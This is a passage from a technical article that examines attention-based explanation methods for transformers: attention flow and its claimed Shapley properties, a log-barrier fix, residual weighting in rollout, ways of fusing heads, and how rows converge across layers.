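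Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, set out to prove that flow scores have these properties. They treat the tokens of a single layer as players and define a group's payoff as the flow through its members. In their proof, the maximum-flow algorithm runs only once, on the whole graph, and tokens in the same layer have no edges between them, so blocking one token removes its outflow and leaves the others' unchanged. Each token adds the same amount whatever order the tokens join in, so its average contribution is its outflow.

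"The flow through a group" is ambiguous. It could mean the new maximum flow after blocking everything outside the group, or the sum of the members' parts of the original flow.

If the maximum flow is recomputed as each token is added, the tokens' contributions aren't independent. Metzger and colleagues give a counterexample in which one token attends to two others with a weight of 0.5 each, while the next layer attends to that token with a weight of only 0.5. Either of the two others can use the full capacity of the edge to the next layer, so whichever is added first increases the flow by 0.5 and the other adds nothing.

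The same happens in the three-token example. Patch b adds 0.55 if it joins first, 0.4 if it joins after [CLS] alone, 0.15 after patch a alone, and nothing if it joins last. Averaging over all six orders gives Shapley values of 0.35 for [CLS], 0.375 for a and 0.275 for b. These differ from the flow scores of 0.5, 0.65 and 0.55, and they rank [CLS] above b instead of below it.

Keeping one flow, as the proof does, avoids this but requires choosing which flow to keep. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025), in *Generalized Attention Flow*, point out that a network usually has many maximum flows. For example, when as much as possible is sent from the final [CLS] token to all three input tokens together, the total is always 1, but patch a may receive anything from 0.1 to 0.65 of it, and patch b anything from 0 to 0.55. Rollout's scores are one of these solutions, since they add up to 1 and respect every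 capacity. Which solution an algorithm returns depends on how it is implemented. When Azarkhalili and Libbrecht built the same network twice, with the edges reversed the second time, the solver returned different token scores for every sentence they tried.

They conclude that such scores can't be Shapley values, because Shapley values are unique. More exactly, each maximum flow defines its own payoff, and the outflows are the Shapley values for that payoff. The scores are still arbitrary, since there is no reason to choose one maximum flow over another. Abnar and Zuidema's original method avoids this because it solves a separate maximum-flow problem for each input token and uses only the maximum value, which is unique even when several flows achieve it.

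Metzger and colleagues use that fact by defining a group's payoff as the sum of its members' separate maximum flows, which makes each flow score a Shapley value by definition. They call the result trivial.

### The log-barrier repair

Azarkhalili and Libbrecht keep the joint flow and make it unique by adding a penalty. If f_e is the flow on edge e and u_e its capacity, they minimize

−(value of the flow) − μ Σ_e [log f_e + log(u_e − f_e)]

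The logarithms go to minus infinity as an edge becomes empty or full, so the penalty pushes the flow on every edge towards the middle of its range. For any μ above zero, exactly one flow minimizes the whole expression. As μ shrinks towards zero, that flow approaches one particular maximum flow.

In the three-token example, when the penalty applies only to the attention edges, the limit is about 0.35 for [CLS], 0.344 for a and 0.306 for b.

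| Score | [CLS] | a | b | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.35 | 0.335 | 0.315 | 1 |
| Separate maximum flows | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 1.7 |
| Shapley values, flow found again for each group | 0.35 | 0.375 | 0.275 | 1 |
| Joint maximum flow, possible range | 0.2 to 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.65 | 0 to 0.55 | 1 |
| Joint maximum flow with log barrier | 0.35 | 0.344 | 0.306 | 1 |

The repaired scores are within 0.01 of rollout's. This network is too small to show whether that holds in general, but the result is a reason to compare the two before committing compute to the optimization.

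The barrier solves the uniqueness problem but not the other one. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht prove that their scores are Shapley values by repeating the 2021 argument, in which the algorithm runs once and a group's payoff is the sum of its members' outflows.

### What the Shapley label guarantees

In both surviving versions, the payoff of a group is the sum of its members' scores. Game theorists call such a game additive, and each member's Shapley value is its own score. Any list of numbers can be made into Shapley values this way. For example, if three tokens have scores of 3, 1 and 4, those are also their Shapley values. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky say that rollout scores cannot be Shapley values, but the same definition would make them Shapley values too. Calling flow scores Shapley values is therefore no reason to prefer flow to rollout.

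The four conditions also don't help much in practice. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky suggest that if a token has zero flow at one layer but not at the layer before, the model must have finished extracting the token's information about the label by then. But softmax weights are always positive, so exact zeros don't occur except through rounding. Even an exact zero would show only that the token contributed nothing to the flow.

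They also propose treating a group of tokens as one player, which would be useful for phrases or for objects that cover many patches. In the additive game, a group's score is the sum of its members' scores. For patches a and b, the separate flows add up to 1.2, but [CLS] can send at most 0.8 to the pair.

The biggest limitation is using total flow as the payoff. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky acknowledge that total flow doesn't reflect whether a prediction is correct, though they say it reflects the model's confidence. When the flow starts from [CLS] alone, it can't reflect confidence either, because each row of every matrix adds up to 1, so the total is 1 for every input.

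Attention flow can give a low score to a token that sharply changes the model's output, as an example from Metzger and colleagues shows. They gave a sentiment classifier the sentence "John is a good killer", and it assigned a probability of 0.89 to "negative". Adding a smiley at the end cut this to 0.10, and "positive" became the most likely label. Flow gave "killer" the highest score of any ordinary token in both versions, and it gave the smiley a low score. Some individual heads had a flow of 1.0 to the smiley, but averaging the heads hid this.

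A Shapley value with the model's output as its payoff would address this, and such methods exist. The exact calculation requires running the model on every possible group of tokens, about 2 × 10⁵⁹ runs for 197 tokens. In practice, people sample a limited number of token orderings, and Ethayarajh and Jurafsky note that the error bounds can be loose. Attention flow takes polynomial time, which was part of its appeal, but it is fast because computing its payoff doesn't involve running the model on those groups.

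### Generalized Attention Flow in benchmarks

Azarkhalili and Libbrecht tested three sets of capacities with their log-barrier method: attention weights, the gradients of those weights, and the product of the two with negative values removed. Unlike the original network, theirs treats all the final tokens as sources, even though the classifier uses only [CLS], and leaves the residual connection out of the capacities.

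The table shows how much the probability of the predicted label drops on average when the highest-scoring 10% to 90% of the tokens are masked, in steps of ten percentage points. A larger drop is better. The models are BERT models fine-tuned on five text-classification datasets. The last row gives the best result on each dataset among all eleven methods from earlier work.

| Method | SST-2 | IMDB | Yelp | Amazon | AG News |
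|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.348 | 0.329 | 0.383 | 0.353 | 0.301 |
| Rollout | 0.322 | 0.354 | 0.260 | 0.304 | 0.249 |
| Flow, attention weights | 0.371 | 0.313 | 0.398 | 0.388 | 0.352 |
| Flow, attention × gradient | 0.427 | 0.498 | 0.429 | 0.439 | 0.398 |
| Best earlier method | 0.405 | 0.371 | 0.443 | 0.434 | 0.393 |

Flow with plain attention weights beats rollout on every dataset except IMDB, sometimes by a wide margin, but it never has the best score. Raw attention also beats rollout on four of the five datasets. With gradient-weighted capacities, flow has the best score on every dataset except Yelp. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht attribute the Yelp result to slang and typing errors in the reviews, but they didn't test that explanation.

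Masking the lowest-scoring tokens first, where a smaller drop is better, gives similar results. The gradient-weighted version again does best on every dataset except Yelp. Plain flow beats rollout on four datasets, the exception being Amazon, where plain flow has a drop of 0.388 and a log-odds score of −1.923. Both figures are the same as those for masking the highest-scoring tokens, so this is probably a copying error.

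On the sentence "although this dog is not cute, it is very smart", plain attention flow spread its scores almost evenly and did not highlight "smart", while the gradient-weighted version highlighted both "smart" and "cute". Each flow method took about 2.3 seconds, compared with 0.15 seconds for rollout.

Most of the improvement seems to come from the gradients. On IMDB, changing the capacities but keeping the same flow algorithm raises the score from 0.313 to 0.498. The benchmark doesn't include a version of rollout that multiplies the same gradient-weighted matrices, so we cannot tell whether solving a maximum-flow problem adds anything once the gradients are included.

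## Choosing the weight of the residual connection

Standard rollout assumes that a token's old state and its attention update count equally. The equal split comes from treating attention as a plain average of the token vectors. Suppose instead that the value and output projections multiplied every vector by the same number c. The layer would compute V + cAV, and dividing each row of I + cA by its sum, 1 + c, gives

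rI + (1 − r)A, with r = 1/(1 + c)

The number r is the residual weight. It is the standard 0.5 when c is 1, and 0.9 when the projections shrink every vector to a ninth of its size. Some papers instead specify the weight on the attention matrix. *Fragment-Aware Vision Transformers for Fresco-Fragment Style Classification* (2026) writes the layer as αA + (1 − α)I, so a residual weight of 0.9 corresponds to an α of 0.1.

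The usual choice is still to weight attention and the residual connection equally. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) does this in a benchmark of explanation methods for image models, and *Interior Interpretability with Attention Rollout* (Biccari, Huang and Zuazua, 2026) does it for models that predict a person's age from metabolic measurements.

### What the equal split leaves out

*DAVE* (2026) writes a residual attention layer in a ViT as the identity plus an operator made up of the attention matrix and a weight matrix. The weight matrix is built from the value and output projections, and it transforms each token's vector. The general form above replaces the weight matrix with a single number, although no real layer multiplies every vector by the same number.

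Changing r cannot recover all of the lost detail. It scales the contributions of all attended tokens equally, so a token with a large attention weight and a very short value vector still ranks too high.

Layer normalization also affects the balance between a token's old state and the update. It rescales the token's vector to a standard size, then multiplies each dimension by a learned factor. BERT normalizes the sum of the old state and the update, and the learned factors can favour dimensions in which one of them is larger. ViT normalizes only the copy that enters the sublayer, so the old state itself is not rescaled and can grow from layer to layer, which makes later updates relatively smaller.

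Rollout also leaves out the feed-forward sublayer, which is nonlinear and can therefore amplify one token's contribution while suppressing another's.

An update can also cancel part of the old state. Suppose that in one dimension the old state is 4 and the update is −1, so the new state is 3. Weighting by size gives the update a share of 1/5, the same as if it were +1. If the update were −4, the new state would be 0, but the old state and the update would still each get a share of 1/2.

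Biccari and colleagues acknowledge most of these omissions. They treat rollout as a description of how attention spreads across tokens, and they say explicitly that it is not a faithful attribution for the whole model.

### What r controls

At each layer, a path through the network either takes the residual connection, with weight r, or an attention step, with weight 1 − r. Over L layers, the number of attention steps therefore follows a binomial distribution with L trials and probability 1 − r. For 12 layers:

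| Residual weight r | Average attention steps | Weight on the path with no attention steps | Weight on paths with at most one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 0.0002 | 0.003 |
| 0.8 | 2.4 | 0.07 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.28 | 0.66 |

An attention step doesn't always lead to another token, because tokens also attend to themselves.

At r = 0.5, almost all the weight is on paths with several attention steps. At r = 0.9, more than a quarter is on the path that stays at [CLS] throughout, which the heatmap leaves out. Just over half of the rest is on paths with a single attention step, which reach a patch only if [CLS] attends directly to it in some layer. As r approaches 1, the patch scores therefore become proportional to the sum of the [CLS] rows of the raw attention matrices across all layers, with no correction for mixing.

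The three-token example shows how much can depend on this choice:

| Residual weight r | [CLS] | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.335 | 0.315 |
| 0.9 | 0.846 | 0.053 | 0.101 |

Patch a leads at r = 0 and at r = 0.5, but at r = 0.9 patch b scores almost twice as high. Much of a's score comes from the path through b, which needs an attention step in both layers. The weight of that path is 0.64(1 − r)², which falls from 0.16 at r = 0.5 to 0.0064 at r = 0.9. Patch b can be reached with one attention step and one residual step. The two patches swap places at r = 0.53, so a leads only narrowly at the standard setting of r = 0.5.

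The attention matrices don't depend on r, so you can try other values without rerunning the model. If the top patches differ between r = 0.5 and r = 0.9, the map reflects the choice of r as much as the model.

### Measured shares in language models

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, objected that the equal split had no justification and measured the actual balance. They split the output of each attention block exactly into a sum of vectors, one for each input token, plus a constant. The block includes the residual connection and the layer normalization after it, but not the feed-forward sublayer. For each token, their measure, the context share, is the length of the combined vector from all other tokens divided by the sum of that length and the length of the vector from the token itself.

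In BERT-base, the context share averaged 18.8% on Wikipedia text. Standard rollout implies 48.6%, slightly under half because tokens also attend to themselves. The measured share corresponds to a residual weight of about 0.81. With that weight, a 12-layer path would include 2.3 attention steps on average, compared with 6 in standard rollout. RoBERTa-base, a similar model with a different training procedure, had an average context share of 16.2%.

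Context shares in BERT-base varied widely around the average, from 1.3% to 61.3%. They were generally higher in early layers than in late ones. In the middle and later layers, they were higher for masked words (19–30%, compared with 15–20% overall), which makes sense because the model has to infer a masked word from its context. The average share also differed with model size, from 37% in BERT-tiny to 15% in BERT-large.

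The update is small partly because the value and output projections shrink vectors in BERT-base and BERT-large. Kobayashi and colleagues estimated that a typical vector shrinks to 0.88 of its length in BERT-base and 0.80 in BERT-large, but grows by a factor of 1.86 in BERT-tiny. BERT also gives a lot of attention to frequent tokens whose transformed vectors are short, so much of the attention weight adds very little. Without layer normalization, the context share in BERT-base would be 22.3%, so normalization accounts for only a small part of the gap.

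*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) objects that the old state already contains context added by earlier layers, so a low context share in one layer doesn't mean that a token contains little context. This is a fair objection to interpreting a single layer's figure in isolation, but it matters less for rollout, because multiplying the layers' matrices carries forward the context already mixed into the old state.

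### Measured shares in vision transformers

The BERT figures don't apply directly to image models, partly because ViT places its normalization differently. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* divided the length of the old state by the length of the update for each token and sublayer in ViT-B/16. If we ignore direction, a ratio of 1 corresponds to r = 0.5 and a ratio of 9 to r = 0.9.

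The ratio changed sharply halfway through the network. In the first half, [CLS] mostly kept its old state, while the patch tokens received relatively large updates. In the second half, this reversed. No single r fits this pattern, so a rollout for this model would need a low residual weight for [CLS] in the upper layers, where it collects information, and a high one for the patches it attends to. Standard rollout uses 0.5 for both, so it probably overstates how much those patches mix with each other late in the network.

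Many newer models also use LayerScale, which multiplies a sublayer's output by a learned vector before adding it to the old state. *MetaFormer Baselines for Vision* (2022) gives a typical starting value of 0.00001, so r is close to 1 at the start of training. That paper favors scaling the old state instead, with factors that start at 1. *Going deeper with Image Transformers* (2021) found that LayerScale made the length of the update relative to the old state more even across the layers of a 36-block model. According to *ViT-5* (2026), LayerScale is now a default part of many vision transformers, including DINOv3.

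Standard rollout ignores these learned factors, so two layers with the same attention matrix get the same table of proportions, even if one scales its update down a hundredfold. The factors alone don't determine r, which also depends on the size of the sublayer's output. But software can record the old state and the scaled update during the forward pass and compare their lengths.

### Rollout with measured weights

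Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2022), in *GlobEnc*, put measured shares into the product. Their measurement covers both normalization steps of each BERT layer, but leaves out the direct effect of the feed-forward sublayer. For each token i with a context share of c_i, they build the row like this:

1. Set the token's attention to itself to zero and rescale the rest of its row to sum to 1.
2. Multiply that row by c_i.
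3. Give the remaining 1 − c_i to the token itself.

For example, patch b in layer 1 of the three-token model has the attention row (0, 0.8, 0.2). With a context share of 0.2, its new row is (0, 0.2, 0.8). Removing the self-attention first avoids counting it twice, since the measured share already accounts for it. The layers then multiply as usual.

The table shows the average rank correlation between the resulting scores and gradient × input, which multiplies each token's vector by the gradient of the class score. The model is BERT-base, fine-tuned on sentiment (SST-2), inference between sentences (MNLI) and hate speech (HateXplain). In the rows marked "vector lengths", the length of each token's weighted, transformed vector replaces its attention weight.

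| Table used for each layer | SST-2 | MNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights, no residual | −0.11 | −0.06 | 0.12 |
| Attention weights, r = 0.5 | −0.24 | −0.05 | 0.13 |
| Attention weights, measured shares | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Vector lengths, r = 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Vector lengths, actual residual | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| The same, with first normalization | −0.21 | −0.06 | 0.08 |
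| The same, with both normalizations (GlobEnc) | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

Replacing the fixed residual weight of 0.5 with measured shares helped on all three datasets. It also helped with BERT-large and ELECTRA, but the correlation on SST-2 stayed negative for both (−0.10). For BERT-base on SST-2 and MNLI, using vector lengths with the weight fixed at 0.5 helped more than correcting the residual weight alone.

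The row with only the first normalization weakens the case for the 18.8% figure, because it uses the same measurement that produced that figure. Leaving normalization out changes the average context share by only 3.5 percentage points but raises the correlation on SST-2 from −0.21 to 0.73, so a realistic average doesn't ensure a high correlation. Modarressi and colleagues found that a few dimensions have extreme learned factors in the two normalization steps, and that the factors in one step tend to counteract those in the other. They suspect that including only one step distorts the lengths.

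Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, avoid lengths as the measure of contribution. Their method, ALTI, scores each token's vector by how close it comes to the block's output y:

score = max(0, ‖y‖ − ‖y − contribution‖)

The double bars stand for the sum of absolute values, which gives extreme dimensions less influence than Euclidean length does. Dividing each row by its sum gives the layer's table. The token's own contribution already includes the residual connection. In the earlier example with an old state of 4 and an update of −1, the old state scores 2 and the update scores 0. ALTI therefore avoids counting the subtraction as support, but it also doesn't record that the update removed a quarter of the old state.

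ALTI did well in deletion tests. When Ferrando and colleagues removed the highest-scoring tokens from SST-2 sentences, BERT's confidence fell by an average of 0.074 with standard rollout, 0.174 with GlobEnc and 0.317 with ALTI. It fell by 0.223 with integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a blank input. Most of ALTI's lead seems to come from the switch to closeness, because ALTI still scored 0.300 when it used ordinary length instead of absolute values, compared with 0.134 for a rollout of plain vector lengths.

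Measured residuals do worse in blank-out tests. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* had BERT fill in a masked word whose form depended on another word in the sentence, and compared each method's scores with the effect of blanking out each token. Combined by rollout, vector lengths without the residual had a correlation of 0.19. Adding the actual residual cut this to 0.03. GlobEnc scored −0.01 and ALTI 0.17. The paper's own method, Value Zeroing, scored highest at 0.26. It has no separate term for the residual connection. Instead, it sets one token's value vectors to zero, keeps the attention weights, and measures how much each token's output changes after the whole layer, including the feed-forward sublayer.

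GlobEnc scored 0.77 against gradients and −0.01 here, but the tasks and measures differ, so the results don't strictly contradict each other. Still, agreement with gradients is weak evidence that a map predicts the effect of removing a token.

For vision transformers, *Token Transformation Matters* (Wu, Duan and colleagues, 2024) replaces the equal split with weights computed from each token's vector before and after transformation. The method multiplies column j of the attention matrix by the ratio of the two vectors' lengths for token j, and by a factor that is larger when the vectors point in similar directions, then adds the identity matrix. It uses a similar matrix for each feed-forward sublayer. Wu and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on deletion and segmentation tests, but their method also uses class gradients, so the gain over rollout can't be attributed to the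 new balance alone.

The direction factors also tend to raise the residual weight. They come from a softmax over the tokens, so they sum to 1 and average about 0.005 in a 197-token model. If the projections left lengths unchanged, the residual weight would be around 0.995 even before the gradients are applied. A larger image has more patches, so its residual weight would be higher still, even if the model kept no more of each token's old state.

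## Combining the heads within a layer

ViT-Base computes twelve attention matrices in every layer, one per head, but rollout and flow need a single matrix per layer. The rule for combining them is called head fusion. Abnar and Zuidema took the mean "for simplicity". Common software also offers the maximum and the minimum, and the three rules can rank the same patches differently.

Skipping fusion and following each head separately through the whole network doesn't work, because the heads share one state between layers.

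### Why heads mix

Each head in ViT-Base produces a vector r of length 64 for every token. The layer joins the twelve vectors end to end and multiplies the result by a matrix W, the output projection. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, point out that this is the same as cutting W into twelve blocks, one per head, and adding up the results:

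W [r₁, …, r₁₂] = W₁r₁ + W₂r₂ + … + W₁₂r₁₂

The layer adds this sum to the token's old state, and every head in the next layer reads from the new state. Head 3 of the next layer therefore has no special connection to head 3 of this one. Abnar and Zuidema attribute the mixing of heads to the feed-forward sublayer, but it would also happen in a model with only attention.

Heads in different layers don't necessarily interact. Each head writes to a subspace of at most 64 dimensions in the 768-dimensional state, and a later head may read from directions that the earlier one barely writes to. Elhage and colleagues call two heads acting in sequence a "virtual attention head". Its attention pattern is the product of the two heads' attention matrices, and its effect on the content is the product of their value and output weights. If the second product is close to zero, the pair passes on almost no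 information, however large the attention weights are.

### An average over 8.9 trillion head sequences

Take two layers with two heads each, with matrices A₁ and A₂ in the lower layer and B₁ and B₂ in the upper one. Multiplying the averages gives

½(B₁ + B₂) · ½(A₁ + A₂) = ¼(B₁A₁ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁ + B₂A₂)

Each term on the right uses one head per layer, and every combination appears once. With H heads and L layers there are Hᴸ terms, each with a weight of 1/Hᴸ. The residual connection doesn't change this, since averaging 0.5I + 0.5A_h over the heads gives the usual Â. Rollout on ViT-Base is therefore the average of 12¹², or about 8.9 trillion, separate rollouts, one for every way of choosing a head in each layer. (For attention flow, the score is at least as large as the average over these sequences, because an average of valid flows is itself a valid flow in the averaged network.)

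The equal weights are hard to defend if only a few heads matter for a prediction. If one head in each layer carries all the relevant information, routes that use only those heads and the residual connections get (0.5 + 0.5/12)¹² of the total weight, or 0.06%. With three relevant heads per layer they get 0.4%, and with six they get 3%.

The map then depends on the other heads. If they spread their attention evenly, they add about the same amount to every patch, so the right patches can still rank first but with little contrast. If they concentrate on the same patches, such as the outlier patches in the background of DINOv2 images, the map may highlight those instead.

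Elhage and colleagues measured how much sequences of heads contribute in a small language model with two attention layers and no feed-forward sublayers. When they kept the attention patterns fixed and removed the contribution of every path through two heads in a row, the model's loss changed only slightly. Standard rollout would put a quarter of its weight on such paths. They speculate that virtual heads matter more in larger models, so the result may not carry over to ViT-Base, but it shows that a model need not use all its head sequences equally.

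### How much heads differ

In 2019, Voita and colleagues measured the importance of individual heads with relevance propagation, which passes a score backwards through the network. *An Attention Matrix for Every Decision* (Mylonas, Mollas and Tsoumakas, 2022) cites work on BERT in which switching off certain heads did not reduce performance and sometimes improved it.

*How Does Attention Work in Vision Transformers?* (2023) removed heads one at a time and measured the effect on predictions across many images. Two heads in the first layer stood out. Removing one of them for a photo of a macaw dropped "macaw" from the model's top five answers. A head in the second layer makes every patch attend to the patch directly above it. Removing that head changed the layer's activations a lot but barely changed the final predictions.

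The same study also removed some of a head's connections while keeping the rest. For the macaw photo, one of the two first-layer heads mattered because of attention between patches, and the other because of [CLS]'s attention to itself. Rollout credits the latter to the [CLS] input token, whose score the heatmap leaves out, so even a perfect set of head weights wouldn't make the second head's contribution visible.

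These results probably overstate the importance of early heads somewhat, since removing one gives all the later layers unfamiliar inputs. They are still hard to reconcile with giving every head a weight of one-twelfth.

### Mean, maximum and minimum

Suppose one of twelve heads gives patch p a weight of 0.9 and patch q a weight of 0.08, while the other eleven each give p 0.05 and q 0.2.

| Patch | First head | Each other head | Mean | Maximum | Minimum |
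|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| q | 0.08 | 0.2 | 0.19 | 0.2 | 0.08 |

The mean and the minimum both favour q, while the maximum favours p by a wide margin. Which answer is better depends on what the first head does, which the attention weights don't show.

Taking the mean assumes that all heads have about the same effect on the token's state. If only the first head matters, averaging dilutes its weights with those of the other heads, so p loses most of its lead or falls behind, and the map looks hazy. In their appendix, Abnar and Zuidema describe summing the heads instead. This gives the same map only if the code divides the sum by 12 before adding the identity matrix. Adding the identity to the undivided sum would reduce the residual weight from 1/2 to 1/13.

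Maximum fusion treats a strong weight in any head as a sign of importance. It takes the largest weight available at each step of a path through the tokens, so before rescaling, the path's score is the highest that any of the 8.9 trillion head sequences gives it. A single sharp but unimportant head can then dominate. For example, the head that attends to the patch above would smear highlights upwards by one patch. Elhage and colleagues also describe heads that attend to a default token when they find no match. That token's value vector is small, so the head moves little information, but maximum fusion counts the full attention weight.

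Taking the minimum across heads treats a connection as important only if every head makes it. This removes patterns peculiar to individual heads, including those of specialized heads. In the example, p gets a weight of 0.05, even though its weight in the first head is 0.9. Minimum-fused maps tend to show a few isolated patches, and an object that only one or two heads attend to can disappear.

Maximum and minimum fusion also change the residual weight, often without the user noticing, because only the mean gives rows that sum to 1. If each head in the example spreads its remaining attention evenly over the other tokens, the [CLS] row sums to 1.85 with the maximum and 0.15 with the minimum. Adding the identity and rescaling then gives residual weights of 0.35 and 0.87, compared with 0.5 for the mean. Two maps meant to differ only in head fusion may therefore also differ in how many attention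 steps they follow. Rescaling each fused row to sum to 1 before adding the identity keeps the residual weight at 0.5 and makes the comparison fairer.

Unequal row sums can also expose a coding error. In PyTorch, `a / a.sum(dim=-1)` divides column j of a square matrix by the sum of row j, when each row should be divided by its own sum. The mistake has no effect with mean fusion and no discarding, because all the sums are equal, but with the maximum it lowers the scores of patches for which the heads attend to different places. OpenXAI's *attn rollout*, the code page for the PnPXAI library, uses the correct version, `a / a.sum(dim=-1, keepdim=True)`.

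### Discarding the lowest weights

Discarding the lowest weights, usually after fusing the heads, assumes they are noise, but small weights can add up. If [CLS] gives a weight of 0.01 to each of 60 patches on a large dog and 0.1 to one patch of sky, the dog gets six times as much attention as the sky. A cutoff of 0.015 would remove the dog and keep the sky. When discarding fails, the map breaks up into a few bright spots, and large objects lose their interiors.

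The order of averaging and discarding also matters. If the code discarded weights head by head, a weight of 0.12 from a single head would pass this cutoff. If the other heads' weights for that patch are near zero, averaging first reduces the weight to 0.01, and the cutoff removes it.

The GitHub repository that popularized these options recommends the minimum, or the maximum combined with discarding, over the mean. Combining the maximum with discarding makes some sense, because the maximum keeps the large weights from all twelve heads, and without discarding each row would have too many of them. *Predicting Depression and Anxiety Risk in Dutch Neighborhoods from Street-View Images* (2024) used this code and discarded 80% of the weights. It describes an example with 90% discarded as "more crisp and informative", though discarding weights makes any map crisper.

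### Measured comparisons

Mylonas and colleagues compared ways of combining heads in text classifiers based on BERT and DistilBERT. They tried the mean of the heads, the product of the heads, and each of the twelve heads alone. They paired each option with several ways of combining layers and of reading scores from the final matrix, which gave 784 maps per text for BERT. For each text, they then found the map that best matched the words human annotators had marked as reasons for the label.

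Averaging the heads produced the map that agreed best with annotators on 27% of texts, and multiplying them did so on 1%. Among the twelve single heads, the sixth was best on 10% of texts and the others on 5–7% each. Some single head therefore beat the mean on most texts, but there were twelve to choose from. If all 14 options were equally good, each would be best on about 7% of texts. The mean was best almost four times that often, so it is the best default among these options. The comparison didn't include the maximum or minimum, and agreement with annotators measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

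Choosing a different map for each text helped less than these figures might suggest. Mylonas and colleagues had to choose without human annotations, so they used a faithfulness score, which measures how the prediction changes when they replace one token at a time. This naturally raised the faithfulness score, but on four of the five annotated datasets, the chosen maps for BERT matched the human annotations less well than maps from one fixed combination per dataset.

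Another approach is to average the heads with unequal weights. *Decomposed Attention Fusion in MLLMs for Training-Free Video Reasoning Segmentation* (2025) does this for language models that take video, weighting each head by how strongly it attends to image tokens. This reduces the influence of heads that mostly read text, though a head can attend strongly to an image without affecting the answer. Gradient-based weights, as in *GMAR*, improved rollout's deletion score from 12.17 to 10.62 (lower is better), but they also add information about the class.

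Testing the fusion rules on a particular model takes little compute, because one forward pass gives all the attention matrices. Each rule then requires only its own fusion and multiplication, followed by a deletion test on the resulting map.

### Maps for a single head

Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2025), in *There is More to Attention*, run a separate rollout for each head number instead of averaging the heads. They multiply the matrices of head 1 from every layer, then do the same for head 2, and so on. In each of the twelve results, they set values well above the mean to 1 and the rest to 0. The final map is the sum of these binary maps, each weighted by its largest value before thresholding.

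The table compares this method, called RFEM, with ordinary rollout on photos of Mexican buildings (MexCulture) and everyday scenes (SALICON). The insertion test starts without the image content and adds the highest-scoring parts first, so a higher test result is better. The last row shows the correlation with maps of where people looked or pointed with a mouse.

| Measure | MexCulture, RFEM | MexCulture, rollout | SALICON, RFEM | SALICON, rollout |
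|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.323 | 0.345 | 0.323 | 0.324 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.867 | 0.848 | 0.518 | 0.517 |
| Correlation with human maps | 0.450 | 0.410 | 0.603 | 0.550 |

RFEM matches the human maps better on both datasets, but its advantage in the deletion and insertion tests is small on MexCulture and almost zero on SALICON. RFEM also changes the thresholding and the final weighting, so these results don't show that separating the heads helps.

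There is a more basic problem with multiplying heads that share a number: the numbers are arbitrary. Take a model with two layers and two heads, and ignore the residual connection. In layer 1, head 1 makes patch b read from patch a, while every other token, and every token in head 2, reads only from itself. In layer 2, [CLS] reads from itself in head 1 and from b in head 2. Now swap the two heads in layer 2, along with their weights. The network computes exactly the same function, but the per-head scores change:

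| Method | [CLS] | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the heads in each layer | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Same-numbered heads, then averaged | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Same-numbered heads after the swap, then averaged | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Mean fusion gives the same scores before and after the swap. Multiplying same-numbered heads moves the whole score from b to a, because this method includes only two of the four head sequences, and which two depends on the numbering. In ViT-Base, the method includes only 12 of the 8.9 trillion head sequences.

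Metzger and colleagues acknowledge that each head can use the output of all the heads below it, but they defend single-head attention flow on the practical grounds that heads tend to keep the same task from layer to layer. In one example, a model translated "The pilot lost her suitcase" into German and made the pilot male. Flow for one head gave more weight to "pilot", "lost" and "her", and flow for another gave more weight to "pilot" and "suitcase". They conclude that the first head is the place to look for the source of the gender bias. That is a reasonable lead, but they didn't remove either head to see whether the translation changed. It is also unclear why heads with the same number in different layers would share a task, since the usual random starting weights don't favour any pairing.

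The single-head version of rollout that Abnar and Zuidema describe doesn't depend on how the heads are numbered, because it fuses all the heads in the layers below the one being examined. Applied to the last layer of ViT-Base, it gives twelve maps that show where each head's input could have come from. The average of these maps contributes exactly half of the standard rollout map, and the [CLS] row of the rollout through layer 11 contributes the other half. Comparing the twelve maps can show which last-layer heads contribute to a highlight in the standard map, although the heads in the first eleven layers are still averaged.

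## What multiplying many layers does to the map

Once each layer has a single matrix, rollout multiplies a dozen or more of them together. Each multiplication tends to make the rows of the result more alike. In a deep enough model, the map for [CLS] is almost the same as the map for any other token.

### Why the rows converge

Let R be the rollout through the lower layers. One more layer gives ÂR, and row i of this product is a weighted average of the rows of R, with weights from row i of Â. Averaging can't push the rows further apart, and it usually brings them closer together.

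The Dobrushin coefficient κ measures how far apart they still are. It is half the largest distance between two rows:

κ(R) = ½ max_{i,j} Σ_k |R_ik − R_jk|

κ is 0 when all the rows are the same and 1 when two rows put their weight on entirely different tokens. If κ is 0.1, moving at most 10% of a row's weight turns it into any other row.

The κ of a product is at most the product of the κs. Any two rows of Â share at least 1 − κ(Â) of their weight, and this shared part contributes equally to the corresponding rows of ÂR. The remaining weight, at most κ(Â), falls on rows of R that differ by at most κ(R), so the two rows of ÂR differ by at most κ(Â)κ(R). In the three-token example, with the residual connection included, κ is 0.85 for layer 1 and 1 for layer 2, so the κ of their product is at most 0.85. Its actual value is 0.665.

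A larger residual weight r slows the convergence. Rola (2026), in *An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout*, gives this limit for one layer:

κ(rI + (1 − r)A) ≤ r + (1 − r)κ(A)

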